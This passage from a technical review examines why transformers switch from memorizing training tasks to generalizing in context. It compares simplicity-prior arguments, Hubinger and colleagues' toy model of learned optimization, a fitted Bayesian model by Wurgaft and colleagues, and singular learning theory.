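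They tested this by changing only which item the network had to predict. One transformer predicted the target of a new input, as usual, and another predicted a target it had already seen in the context. Both had to compress the context into a short vector first, so that the second network couldn't look up the answer. On linear regression, sums of sine waves and the code-breaking game Mastermind, the network trained on new inputs made smaller errors after short contexts, and the two did about equally well after long ones. In a version with polynomials, the network trained on old inputs fitted the noise by using terms of too high a degree.

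This is good evidence that next-token training favours simple models *within* a sequence. The argument is weaker for the task-diversity threshold, which concerns the complexity of the algorithm in the weights. A complete description of the data has to include the learning algorithm, so the description's length is $L_{\text{preq}}(D; T) + K(T)$, where $K(T)$ is the algorithm's complexity. The training loss contains only the first term.

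In regression, the first term favours memorizing. The memorizing predictor's prequential code needs $\log_2 M$ bits to identify the task, compared with 22.2 for ridge regression, and this difference is the fit advantage calculated above. The list of tasks counts toward $K(T)$, which training doesn't measure. Elmoznino and colleagues reply that training on many tasks keeps $T$ from memorizing any single dataset. Memorizing does require a more complex $T$ as $M$ grows, but this carries no penalty unless something else limits complexity. As future work, they propose adding a level of learning that would minimize the complexity of the algorithm.

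Elmoznino and colleagues suggest in their appendix, without testing it, that capacity may also be a limit in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. Perhaps the network has too little capacity for a complicated prior, and so learns a simpler and broader one. At 64 bits per task, $2^{14}$ tasks take about a million bits, a fiftieth of what the 8-layer network's weights occupy, so raw storage is not obviously the limit. But a network can't use every bit of its weights as memory, and it also has to compare the examples with thousands of stored vectors in a single pass through eight layers, so capacity could still be the limit.

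Their experiments also show that training with a loss that rewards compression doesn't guarantee a good compressor. On Mastermind with plenty of data, an ordinary network trained from scratch on each problem did better than the in-context learner. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose language model from 2024, did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that ignored the guess and based its predictions on how often each answer had occurred so far.

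### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

The missing penalty might come from the architecture instead. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a small network and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. They measured a string's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten it. All the functions that came up often were simple.

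A bias towards simplicity in random networks may not affect trained ones, and the 2018 experiments couldn't test this because they couldn't vary the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights of networks with the tanh activation function from a wider distribution. They trained ten-layer networks with stronger and weaker biases until the networks labelled 64 of the 128 inputs correctly, then tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias generalized much worse when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

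The strength of the bias is relevant to the threshold because it matches the assumption in the inequality. In the network with the usual narrow initial weights, a function's probability fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so the two cancel, and random weights produce each level of complexity about equally often.

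A slightly weaker bias isn't enough. In the network with the widest initial weights, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many of them. Mingard and colleagues then multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity are to fit the training data. This product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found, for several targets and amounts of data. Experiments on small sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images showed a similar pattern, though the researchers couldn't calculate the likelihoods for those.

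This makes a simplicity prior for neural networks credible, but it is not enough to support the threshold argument. The networks were small, fully connected classifiers, while the threshold experiments use transformers and real-valued targets. Mingard and colleagues also note that gradient descent, the training method, may add its own biases.

A more specific problem is that they stopped training as soon as a network made no errors, so every function they compared fitted the training data perfectly. In their calculation, the likelihood of a function on a given training set is either 1 or 0, and only the prior distinguishes between those that fit. The experiments therefore show which function a network tends to find when many fit equally well. At the task-diversity threshold, however, the network ends up with a simpler predictor that fits worse. The experiments don't measure how much fit a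 network will give up for each bit of simplicity, which determines $M$ at the threshold.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* raises a different objection, that simple solutions to hard problems are often shortcuts. A network may rely on a superficial feature that works in its training data, and even on held-out data of the same kind, but fails elsewhere. The paper therefore proposes a bias against solutions that a very small network can find. This is a good reason not to assume that simple solutions generalize, but it is a weaker objection to the explanation of the threshold, which only requires that networks favour simple predictors. In the regression problem, the simple predictor also generalizes, because the experimenter drew the tasks from a distribution with a short description.

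### A similar argument about learned optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made a similar argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), several years before the regression experiments. They asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, their term for a network that itself searches for good actions, instead of a collection of stored rules of thumb. One of their answers is that diverse environments favour search.

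Suppose an environment comes in $M$ versions, each needing a different policy. (Hubinger and colleagues write $N$ for this number.) Training supplies a total of $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits whenever the network runs. The rest goes into tuning rules for the individual versions, which have to share it. Training then selects

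$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{M} + x\right].$$

The first term is the tuning each version receives, which shrinks as $M$ grows. The second term doesn't shrink, because the network can apply its whole search to the current version.

As an invented example, let $P = 5{,}000$ and suppose that building a search procedure takes 1,000 bits and is worth 10 bits to each version. With 50 versions, stored rules alone give each version 100 bits, while building the procedure gives $80 + 10 = 90$. With 200 versions, the rules give 25 bits and the procedure gives $20 + 10 = 30$. The two options are equal at 100 versions. In general, building the procedure is worthwhile when its benefit, added up over all $M$ versions, exceeds the bits needed to build it once, that is, when $Mx > f(x)$.

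The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the versions share nothing, so rules tuned for one are useless for the others. It assumes that $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $M$, because search is much the same procedure for every version. It also assumes that bits from training and bits from search add up, and that training maximizes the worst performance across versions. There's a ceiling on $x$, because a network has limited computation each time it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and they offer no experiments.

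Their second argument is closer to description length. A full list of the turns through a long maze takes many bits to write down, but a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. Training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore find the general solver even with only one maze. A preference for fast programs would favor memorizing the turns, since using stored turns is quicker than searching. The prior in the inequality at the start of this section does not include running time.

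Ridge regression is a doubtful example of an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a search through candidates. The ridge formula's solution minimizes an error, but a network can compute it without searching. The regression experiments therefore support the general idea that diversity favours reusable methods over stored answers, but they provide little evidence about when networks learn to search.

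The two models also make different predictions about longer training. In the condition $Mx > f(x)$, the total $P$ has cancelled out, so once there is enough training to build the search procedure, more training doesn't favor stored rules any further. In the inequality $N\,\Delta L(M) > \Delta K(M)$, more training always helps the memorizing predictor, because its better fit adds evidence in its favor with each sequence. Transience in regression networks is consistent with the second model but not the first.

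## How well does a hierarchical Bayesian model predict the threshold?

The calculation for an ideal learner put the threshold roughly a hundred times too high, because real networks memorize much later than the evidence would justify. Wurgaft and colleagues keep the tradeoff between fit and complexity but add three parameters fitted to the networks' predictions. Their model matches the networks very closely. Whether it predicts the threshold or only describes it depends on how much of that match comes from fitting the three parameters.

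### The model

In this model, the network's answer is a weighted average of the two predictors' answers:

$$f(s) \approx p\, f_{\text{mem}}(s) + (1-p)\, f_{\text{gen}}(s), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

Here $s$ is the sequence so far, $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, and $\eta$ is the natural logarithm of its posterior odds. The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta = 0$. The memorizing predictor has 88% of the weight when $\eta = 2$ and 12% when $\eta = -2$.

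After $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the log odds are

$$\eta(N, M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) - \Delta K(M)^{\beta}.$$

The last term is shorthand for $\ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$, where $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the two predictors' complexities in bits and $\ln 2$ converts bits to natural-log units. Each complexity is raised to the power $\beta$ before the subtraction, so if $\beta = 0.5$ and the complexities are 10,000 and 6,400 bits, the difference in brackets is $100 - 80 = 20$, not $\sqrt{10{,}000 - 6{,}400} = 60$.

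| Number | What it controls | Value for an ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | How quickly further training loses its value as evidence | 0 |
| $\beta$ | How strongly the prior penalizes complexity | 1 |
| $\gamma$ | How much evidence a unit of training provides | 1, if $N$ counts sequences |

With the ideal values, the formula becomes the earlier inequality again.

### How the formula is derived

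The model is an example of rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best a learner can do within its limits. The derivation starts with the network's weights. Let $\Theta_Q$ be the set of all weight settings that make the network compute predictor $Q$ exactly. The posterior probability of $Q$ is then the probability that the weights lie in this set, given the training data. Since all the settings in the set make the same predictions, they give the data the same likelihood, and the log posterior splits into two terms:

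$$\log P(Q \mid \text{data}) = -N L_Q + \log P(\Theta_Q) + \text{constant},$$

where $L_Q$ is the predictor's average loss. The first term measures fit. The second is the share of the prior that falls on weights implementing $Q$. Wurgaft and colleagues then make one assumption about each term.

For the first term, they assume the network's loss falls as a power law, $L(n) \approx L(\infty) + A/n^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as much training halves the excess loss. They add up the excess over $N$ steps, which gives about $A N^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, and divide by the loss of an ideal Bayesian predictor. The result is an effective amount of training, $N_{\text{eff}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, which replaces $N$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence.

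One interpretation is that a network near its final loss has little room to improve, so each new sequence changes it less. But the model also counts less evidence for a network whose loss falls faster, which isn't obviously right. Measuring $\alpha$ from a network's loss curve would be an independent check, but Wurgaft and colleagues instead choose the $\alpha$ that makes the model's predictions match the network's.

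For the second term, they assume $P(\Theta_Q)$ is proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is the simplicity prior from the previous section, and a smaller $\beta$ weakens it.

The derivation has a gap because the paper defines $\gamma$ with a division by $L_Q$, the loss of the predictor under consideration. The evidence term is $N_{\text{eff}} \times L_Q$, so if the definition is taken literally, the two factors of $L_Q$ cancel and both predictors have the same evidence term, however well they fit. The formula works only if the two predictors share one $\gamma$, which is how Wurgaft and colleagues use it.

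A shared $\gamma$ requires a reference loss, and the choice affects whether $\gamma$ stays constant as $M$ changes. The generalizing predictor's average loss would work because it hardly depends on $M$. The memorizing predictor's loss above the noise grows with the number of bits needed to identify the task, from 2 bits with 4 tasks to as many as 12 with 4,096, so using it would make $\gamma$ shrink up to sixfold as $M$ grew. A constant $\gamma$ is therefore a reasonable modelling choice, but it doesn't follow from the derivation.

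### Why would one network average two predictors?

The posterior in the derivation is a probability over weight settings. If it gives each predictor a probability of one half, we should expect half of trained networks to memorize and half to generalize. A single network has only one setting of its weights, so there is no obvious reason for its answers to fall halfway between those of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues say their account is deliberately top-down and leaves open how a network weights the two solutions.

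The weight $p$ also stays the same throughout a sequence. Ordinary Bayesian averaging would update it, because the examples in the context are evidence about which prior is right. In the standard set-up of Raventós and colleagues with $M = 1{,}024$, a full sequence from a training task provides about 12.2 bits in favour of the memorizing predictor, which multiplies its odds by about 4,700. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against memorizing at the start of the sequence would become nearly 5 to 1 in favour by the end.

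The model is Bayesian within each predictor and across training, but it does not use the context to reweight the predictors. One could defend this fixed weight by discounting evidence in the context as heavily as training data, so that a single sequence hardly changes the weight. But each predictor uses the same examples without that discount to infer the hidden task.

### When the network should switch

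Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the number of training steps at which the two predictors are equally probable:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(M)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, a complexity penalty of 20 and a fit advantage of 0.1 per step, the ratio of penalty to advantage is 200. The exponent is 2, so the switch comes after $200^2 = 40{,}000$ steps. If the list of tasks grows until the penalty has doubled to 40 and the advantage has halved to 0.05, the ratio rises to 800 and the switch comes after 640,000 steps, 16 times as late. For a learner with $\alpha = 0$, the same change would delay the switch only fourfold.

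A run of 100,000 steps would therefore end in memorization with the shorter list and in generalization with the longer one. The task-diversity threshold for 100,000 steps lies between the two list sizes.

Wurgaft and colleagues predict that $N^*$ grows faster than in proportion to $M$, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If $K_{\text{mem}}$ is proportional to $M$ and much larger than $K_{\text{gen}}$, and $\Delta L$ falls as $M^{-s}$, then

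$$N^* \propto M^{(\beta + s)/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The time to the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks only if $\beta + s > 1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $s = 0.25$, doubling the number of tasks would exactly double the time to the switch. The prediction depends on the fitted values and on how quickly the fit advantage disappears.

The discounts can easily account for the gap between the ideal learner and the networks of Raventós and colleagues. Suppose the odds are equal at $2^{14}$ tasks, which is close to their crossing point, although the two thresholds are defined differently. At 64 bits per task, an ideal learner would reach equal odds after 128,000 sequences. The training run contained 128 million, so the network would have extracted about a thousandth of the evidence.

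With $\gamma = 1$ and $N$ counted in sequences, either $\alpha = 0.37$ and $\beta = 1$ or $\alpha = 0.52$ and $\beta = 0.8$ gives exactly this reduction. The two pairs also give similar predictions elsewhere. With 1,024 tasks, the predicted switch is at about 0.8 million sequences for the first pair and 0.6 million for the second. Because one measured threshold can't determine the parameters, Wurgaft and colleagues fit them across grids of training times and task counts.

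### Measuring complexity by file compression

Wurgaft and colleagues estimate an upper bound on each predictor's Kolmogorov complexity. They bundle the predictor's Python code with any data it needs, such as the full list of urns for the memorizing predictor. They remove comments and extra spaces from the code and store the data as differences between successive numbers. Then they compress the bundle with each of four standard programs and use the smallest compressed size as $K$.

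Compression hardly shortens the random list, so $K_{\text{mem}}$ is approximately a fixed amount for the code plus a fixed amount per task. Eight numbers stored at 32 bits each take 256 bits, four times the 64 bits that gave nearly full accuracy in the earlier calculation. The compressed size also includes digits that don't affect the predictions.

The estimate leaves out PyTorch, the software library that both predictors call for basic operations such as multiplying matrices. Including it would add the same large amount to both. But leaving it out treats every operation in the library as equally easy to implement, although some may be much harder than others for a transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues mention this limitation, which causes a visible failure in one of their three problems.

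### Fits to three problems

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, the urn problem and a classification problem. In classification, the context contains noisy items, each with one of two labels, and ends with an unlabelled item that is a noisy copy of one of the earlier items. The memorizing predictor compares the last item with the $M$ items it has stored and does not use the rest of the context. The generalizing predictor compares the last item with the other items in the context and copies the label of the closest matches.

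For each problem, they varied the task dimension, the context length and the width of the network's feed-forward layers. For each combination, they trained 11 small transformers, each on a list of between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They recorded the predictions throughout training to produce a map with $N$ on one axis and $M$ on the other. In total, they made 72 maps from 792 training runs.

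They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 80% of the conditions in the grid by minimizing the difference between the weighted average and the network's predictions, and held out the other 20% for validation. They then compared the model's $p$ with the network's relative distance.

| Problem | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between $p$ and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | mean $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
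| Urns | mean rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | mean agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |

The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 makes the same claims in its abstract.

These are close fits for a formula with only three parameters. Fitting a separate mixing weight for every combination of $N$ and $M$ would take over 900 numbers for many of the maps, as Wurgaft and colleagues point out. So the boundary between memorizing and generalizing has a regular shape, and part of a map can be used to fill in the rest. The scores for the network's predictions are weaker evidence, because the two predictors often nearly agree, especially when $M$ is large, and almost any mixture of them will then match the network.

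### What is predicted and what is fitted?

The three numbers are fitted separately for each map, for a total of 216 over 72 maps. Someone who changes the context length or the width must train a new set of networks before the model can locate their threshold. The parameter $\gamma$ also absorbs the batch size, the sequence length and the network's initial loss, so there is little reason to expect the same value to hold for other problems.

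The held-out conditions are a fairly easy test because they belong to the same grid as the fitted ones. Most have fitted neighbours from slightly earlier and later in the same training run, unless the held-out conditions are whole runs or the ends of runs. A model that only interpolated smoothly would also do well on them. A harder test would be to fit the model to networks trained on up to 256 tasks and predict the behaviour of those trained on 4,096, or to fit it at dimension 8 and predict dimension 16 without changing the parameters.

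Wurgaft and colleagues emphasize that $p$ matches the relative distance although they didn't fit it to the relative distance. In regression, however, the two are the same fit in a different form. If $d$ is the relative distance before any clipping to the range from 0 to 1, and all averages use the same sequences, then for any weight $p$

$$D(f, f_p) = D(f, f_d) + (p - d)^2\, D(\text{mem}, \text{gen}),$$

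where $f_p$ is the mixture with weight $p$ and $D$ is the mean squared difference. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $p$. Minimizing the error in the predictions therefore pulls $p$ toward the relative distance, most strongly where the two predictors disagree. The correlation of 0.99 confirms that the formula has a suitable shape, but it adds little to the evidence from the predictions.

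The model does not cover early training. Before training, $N = 0$ and only the complexity term remains, so the formula gives nearly all the weight to the generalizing predictor, which would mean that an untrained network already does ridge regression. To avoid this, Wurgaft and colleagues find the best mixture of the two predictors at each checkpoint and apply the model only once the network is close to it. They chose the cut-offs by judgment. For regression, the network's distance from the mixture must be at most 10% of the way from its smallest value to its largest, and for the other two problems at most 20%.

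This is a reasonable way to set aside a period in which the network has learned neither solution. But it means the model doesn't explain how a network comes to generalize in the first place. The model applies only once the network resembles some mixture of the two predictors, and describes how that mixture then changes.

The fits also use sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues compare their networks with ridge regression on new tasks too, but leave extending the model to new tasks for future work. The threshold matters mainly because networks above it can solve new tasks, and a mixture that matches a network on training tasks might not match it on new ones.

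### Three predictions about training

Wurgaft and colleagues derive three further predictions from the model and test them mostly on urns. The first is that, for a fixed $M$, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. It does, but they had to fit a separate curve to each run, with three more fitted parameters, including the height at which the curve levels off. The model predicts a height of 1, because enough evidence eventually makes memorization certain. At a constant learning rate, some networks appeared to level off before reaching 1, though lowering the rate during training brought some runs closer to the prediction.

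The second prediction is that behaviour should change rapidly near the boundary. Wurgaft and colleagues found the sharpest changes there, measured by the second derivative of the relative distance, but they calculated that derivative from the fitted S-shaped curves. Any such curve bends most around its middle, so this test could hardly have failed.

Their third prediction, that the time to the switch grows faster than $M$, is the most informative because the switching time can be measured without the model. They extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The observed switching times grew faster than the number of urns and followed the predicted curve well at first, but the last two, which best test whether the formula extrapolates, departed from it as memorization slowed.

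### Is the complexity term still a code length?

Removing any of the three parameters makes the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, the model memorizes much too quickly, as the ideal learner did. Without $\beta$, it penalizes complexity too heavily and switches too sharply from one predictor to the other.

To see how large the second problem is, suppose the code for each predictor takes 4,000 bits and a list of 256 tasks takes another 64,000 bits. With $\alpha = 0.5$, we can calculate how much training it takes to raise the memorizing predictor's weight from 12% to 88%.

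| $\beta$ | Complexity penalty, natural-log units | Extra training needed to go from 12% to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 137 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 11 | about 100% |

With $\beta = 1$, a network would switch almost instantly. Real networks change gradually, so the penalty has to be small and $\beta$ has to be well below 1. The value of $\beta$ therefore determines both how the penalty grows with $M$ and how gradual the transition is.

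But with $\beta = 0.3$, adding the list to the code raises the penalty by only about 16 bits. Sixteen bits can single out one item among about 65,000, which is far too little to specify 256 vectors of eight numbers. The penalty also doesn't add up as code lengths do. A second list of 256 random tasks shares nothing with the first, so storing it should take as many bits again, but it raises the penalty by only about 6 bits.

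A prior of this form also can't be normalized over all programs when $\beta$ is below 1. The number of programs of length $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, while the weight given to each falls only as $2^{-K^{\beta}}$, so the total weight is infinite. Mingard and colleagues ran into the same problem with a slightly weaker simplicity bias. The model here avoids it by allowing only two hypotheses, but this leaves unexplained why the network would be limited to those two.

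Wurgaft and colleagues describe $K^{\beta}$ as the difficulty of implementing a predictor in a transformer, which is a better reading than a literal code length. But then the theory of simplicity priors no longer determines the form of the penalty. Since $K_{\text{mem}}$ is roughly a constant plus a multiple of the number of tasks $M$, the penalty is in effect a fitted power of $M$, with constants set by compression. The ablations don't test whether the compressed size matters, because they only remove parameters from the formula. A more demanding test would compare the model with another three-parameter formula, such as one whose penalty depends directly on $M$ instead of on estimated complexity.

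### Width and the classification problem

The model fits the extra memorization in wider networks with a smaller $\beta$. Wurgaft and colleagues found that $\beta$ decayed exponentially as width increased, and suggested that larger networks penalize complexity less. This makes sense, since a wider network has more room to store the training tasks.

However, the model doesn't predict the effect of width, because the formula doesn't include the network's size. $\beta$ can only be fitted after the networks are trained. The main experiments used feed-forward widths of 32, 256 and 512. If the trend in $\beta$ rests on those three, many other decreasing curves would fit about as well. The choice of curve matters for large networks. If $\beta$ kept falling toward zero, $K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}$ would both approach 1, the penalty would vanish, and a very wide network would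 memorize at almost any $M$. Raventós and colleagues saw no visible effect when they widened their 8-layer network, so the decline in $\beta$ probably levels off.

The complexity measure failed in the three classification conditions with a task dimension of 16. With few stored items, the two predictors fitted the training data about equally well and had similar compressed sizes, so the model did not strongly favor either, but the networks clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these conditions, which made memorizing a few items the simpler option. This improved the fit, though the model still gave memorization too little weight at some low values of $M$.

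They report the adjustment openly, and their explanation is plausible. Comparing noisy items and copying a label takes only a few lines of Python, but a transformer may need far more machinery to do it. However, the same reasoning should apply to the other classification conditions, where they left the size unchanged. Moving from 8 numbers per item to 16 didn't make the copying procedure five times as complex. A complexity measure that has to be corrected after the networks' behaviour is known can't independently explain that behaviour.

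### Evidence from later experiments

Turnbull and Simon's task lists provide a test whose results Wurgaft and colleagues' model can't easily match just by adjusting its parameters. Each list contained 256 regression tasks, and the lists had the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis. Ridge regression's average squared error depends only on the mean and covariance, so it is identical for every list. The memorizing predictor always has 256 tasks to choose from, and Turnbull and Simon found that its error on new tasks differed only slightly between lists. So $\Delta L$ and $\Delta K$ should both be nearly the same for every list.

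The formula therefore predicts nearly the same switching time for all the lists. But of the networks trained on the two symmetric lists, only the one whose list kept some excess kurtosis went on to memorize. If symmetric lists consist of mirrored pairs of vectors, an ideal compressor would store only half of each list. The model would then predict earlier memorization than with an ordinary list, but the networks memorized later, if at all.

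One could fit separate values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to each list, but then the model would no longer explain the difference. The experiment suggests that one list can be harder for a network to memorize than another of the same length, for reasons that neither the compressed size nor the final loss captures. Turnbull and Simon raise a different objection, contrasting accounts that mix the two solutions with their own theory, which produces transience without fitting curves to training runs.

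Aswadi and colleagues' objection to comparing predictions also applies to the weighted average. In the two-task example from the start of this report, the memorizing estimate for a hidden task of 0.5 was 0.964 and the generalizing estimate was 0.4. An equal mixture gives 0.682, but so does a predictor that only stores the two training tasks imprecisely, with a Gaussian of width 0.43 around each. An output of 0.682 therefore doesn't show that a network contains the generalizing predictor.

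Using many different inputs would usually distinguish the two explanations, and the fits do use many inputs. The urn problem is more ambiguous, however, because, as Aswadi and colleagues point out, a network's probabilities for the next ball depend only on its average belief about the urn's mix of colours. Two networks with different beliefs but the same averages would make identical predictions, so even measures that compare whole probability distributions could not distinguish them.

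Aswadi and colleagues' method for recovering a network's prior could test the model more directly. If the network averages over the two priors, the recovered prior should have spikes at the $M$ training tasks on top of a smooth background, and the spikes should contain a share $p$ of the total probability. If that share matched the formula's prediction, it would be much stronger evidence for the model than the threshold and transience they have already found in the recovered distributions.

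A good fit also doesn't identify what causes the threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* attributes the first boundary between memorization and generalization in Markov chains to a race between parts of the network that form at different speeds. Such a race could also produce a smooth boundary that shifts as $M$ grows.

Wurgaft and colleagues respond to concerns about their model's abstraction by pointing out that it predicts well across all three problems. They also note that explanations based on particular circuits don't cover all of these problems. Their urn networks have only one layer and never form induction heads, a two-layer copying mechanism used in several accounts of in-context learning, yet they still show transience. This is a good reason to look for a cause that the three problems share, but it doesn't justify measuring complexity by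 file size.

Wurgaft and colleagues largely agree with their critics on that point. They call the simple relation they assume between a program's complexity and how complex it is for a transformer to implement a "crucial limitation", and suggest replacing it with a measure of how many effective parameters the network uses. Carroll and colleagues had already based their account on such a measure. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, this measure, unlike the assumed relation, reflects the architecture, but nobody can calculate it directly for the two ideal predictors, so the account of Carroll and colleagues remains qualitative.

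## What does singular learning theory say about the two solutions?

Wurgaft and colleagues recommend a measure of effective parameters from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters. This measure replaces the length of a predictor's code with how precisely training has to set the network's weights to produce a given behavior. It explains transience better than it explains where the threshold falls.

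### Why counting weights doesn't work

Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of parameters. This count can't distinguish the memorizing solution from the generalizing one, because the transformer has the same number of weights either way. It also includes weights that don't affect the output. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, changing its incoming weights does nothing.

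Two weights are enough to see the problem. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, compare these loss functions:

$$L_1 = w_1^2 + w_2^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_2 = w_1^2 w_2^4.$$

Both losses have a minimum of 0 at the origin. $L_1$ is a round bowl, so moving either weight away from 0 raises the loss. $L_2$ is 0 wherever either weight is 0, so its minima form a cross. A tiny network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ once and by $w_2$ twice has loss $L_2$ if the target output is always 0 and the mean squared input is 1.

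In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 0.008% of points have a loss below 0.0001 for the bowl, compared with 19% for the cross. If we make this cutoff 10,000 times smaller, the bowl's share shrinks 10,000-fold, but the cross's share shrinks only about tenfold, to 2%. Reaching the minimum of the cross therefore takes far less precision, even though both losses have two parameters.

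The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, measures how quickly this volume shrinks. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of it, then for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in both examples. The bowl has $\lambda = 1$ and the cross has $\lambda = 1/4$. Every time we halve the tolerance, we need about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights.

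When no weights are redundant, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, so we can read $2\lambda$ as an effective parameter count. By this count, the cross has half a parameter. Redundancy lowers $\lambda$ and makes it depend on the data, because weights that are useless for one data set may matter for another.

Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of an image classifier and found that it fell with higher learning rates, smaller batches and an explicit penalty on large weights. This could explain why weight decay lowers the task-diversity threshold, since it may favour solutions with a low LLC. But an image classifier is quite different from a regression transformer, and Lau and colleagues did not test the threshold.

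### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over all settings of the weights. After $N$ training sequences, its support for a solution $w^*$ is the total over a neighbourhood $U$ of that solution:

$$Z(U) = \int_U e^{-N L(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $L(w)$ is the average negative log-likelihood per sequence. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/N$ contribute almost nothing. At an excess of $10/N$, for instance, the factor is already $e^{-10}$ of its highest value. So the integral is roughly that highest value, $e^{-N L(w^*)}$, times the volume of weights within $1/N$ of the minimum, which is proportional to $N^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

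$$F = -\ln Z(U) \approx N L(w^*) + \lambda \ln N.$$

The solution with the lower free energy has more of the posterior probability. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log odds between the two solutions:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{mem} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{gen} \mid \text{data})} \approx N\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \ln N,$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the memorizing solution's LLC minus the generalizing solution's. When both gaps are positive and $N$ is not tiny, memorizing wins once $N/\ln N$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$.

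For example, if the loss gap is 0.001 and the LLC gap is 50, the ratio of the LLC gap to the loss gap is 50,000, and the switch comes when $N = 50{,}000 \ln N$, at about 670,000 sequences. If a longer list of tasks halves the loss gap and doubles the LLC gap, the ratio becomes 200,000 and the switch comes at about 3 million sequences.

A fixed complexity penalty, as in the description-length inequality, would have delayed the switch by a factor of 4. Here the factor is about 4.4, because the penalty grows with the data. With an LLC gap of 50, the penalty is 345 natural-log units after a thousand sequences, 691 after a million and 1,036 after a billion. It grows because more data determine each useful weight more precisely, so the learner has to specify more of its digits.

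This is a small effect beside Wurgaft and colleagues' discount on later evidence, which made the delay 16-fold in the earlier example.

The formula can also be read as a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the shortest possible by $\lambda \ln N$, apart from smaller terms. The code gives short descriptions to predictors that occupy a large volume of weight space. This measure of complexity therefore depends on how the network's weights represent predictors, unlike the size of a compressed Python file, which depends on how Python expresses them.

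### A network that passes through ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers on the regression problem, with $M$ ranging from 1 to $2^{15}$ and one transformer given unlimited tasks. Each transformer had 2 layers, a width of 512 and 2.65 million weights. The tasks had 8 dimensions, each sequence had 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.125. They trained each one without weight decay for 150,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or about 154 million sequences.

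At the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks resembled the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more resembled ridge regression. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were in between, and their loss was still falling slowly.

This transition is much narrower than the one Raventós and colleagues observed. Carroll and colleagues used a similar number of training sequences but shallower, wider networks and less noise, so they warn against comparing the results directly.

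Transience appeared clearly between 16 and 128 tasks. With more tasks, the loss on new tasks reached its lowest point later:

| Tasks ($M$) | Training step with the lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

All these turning points fall in the first 50,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising from zero. Later steps in that period changed the weights more than earlier ones, so step counts understate how much more training the larger lists needed.

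### Following the networks without naming the predictors

Loss on new tasks doesn't measure how a network behaves on its training tasks, so Carroll and colleagues included the same first task in every list. They gave every saved version of every network 512 sequences from that task, which produced 8,192 predictions per version. They then analyzed these predictions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of points varies most.

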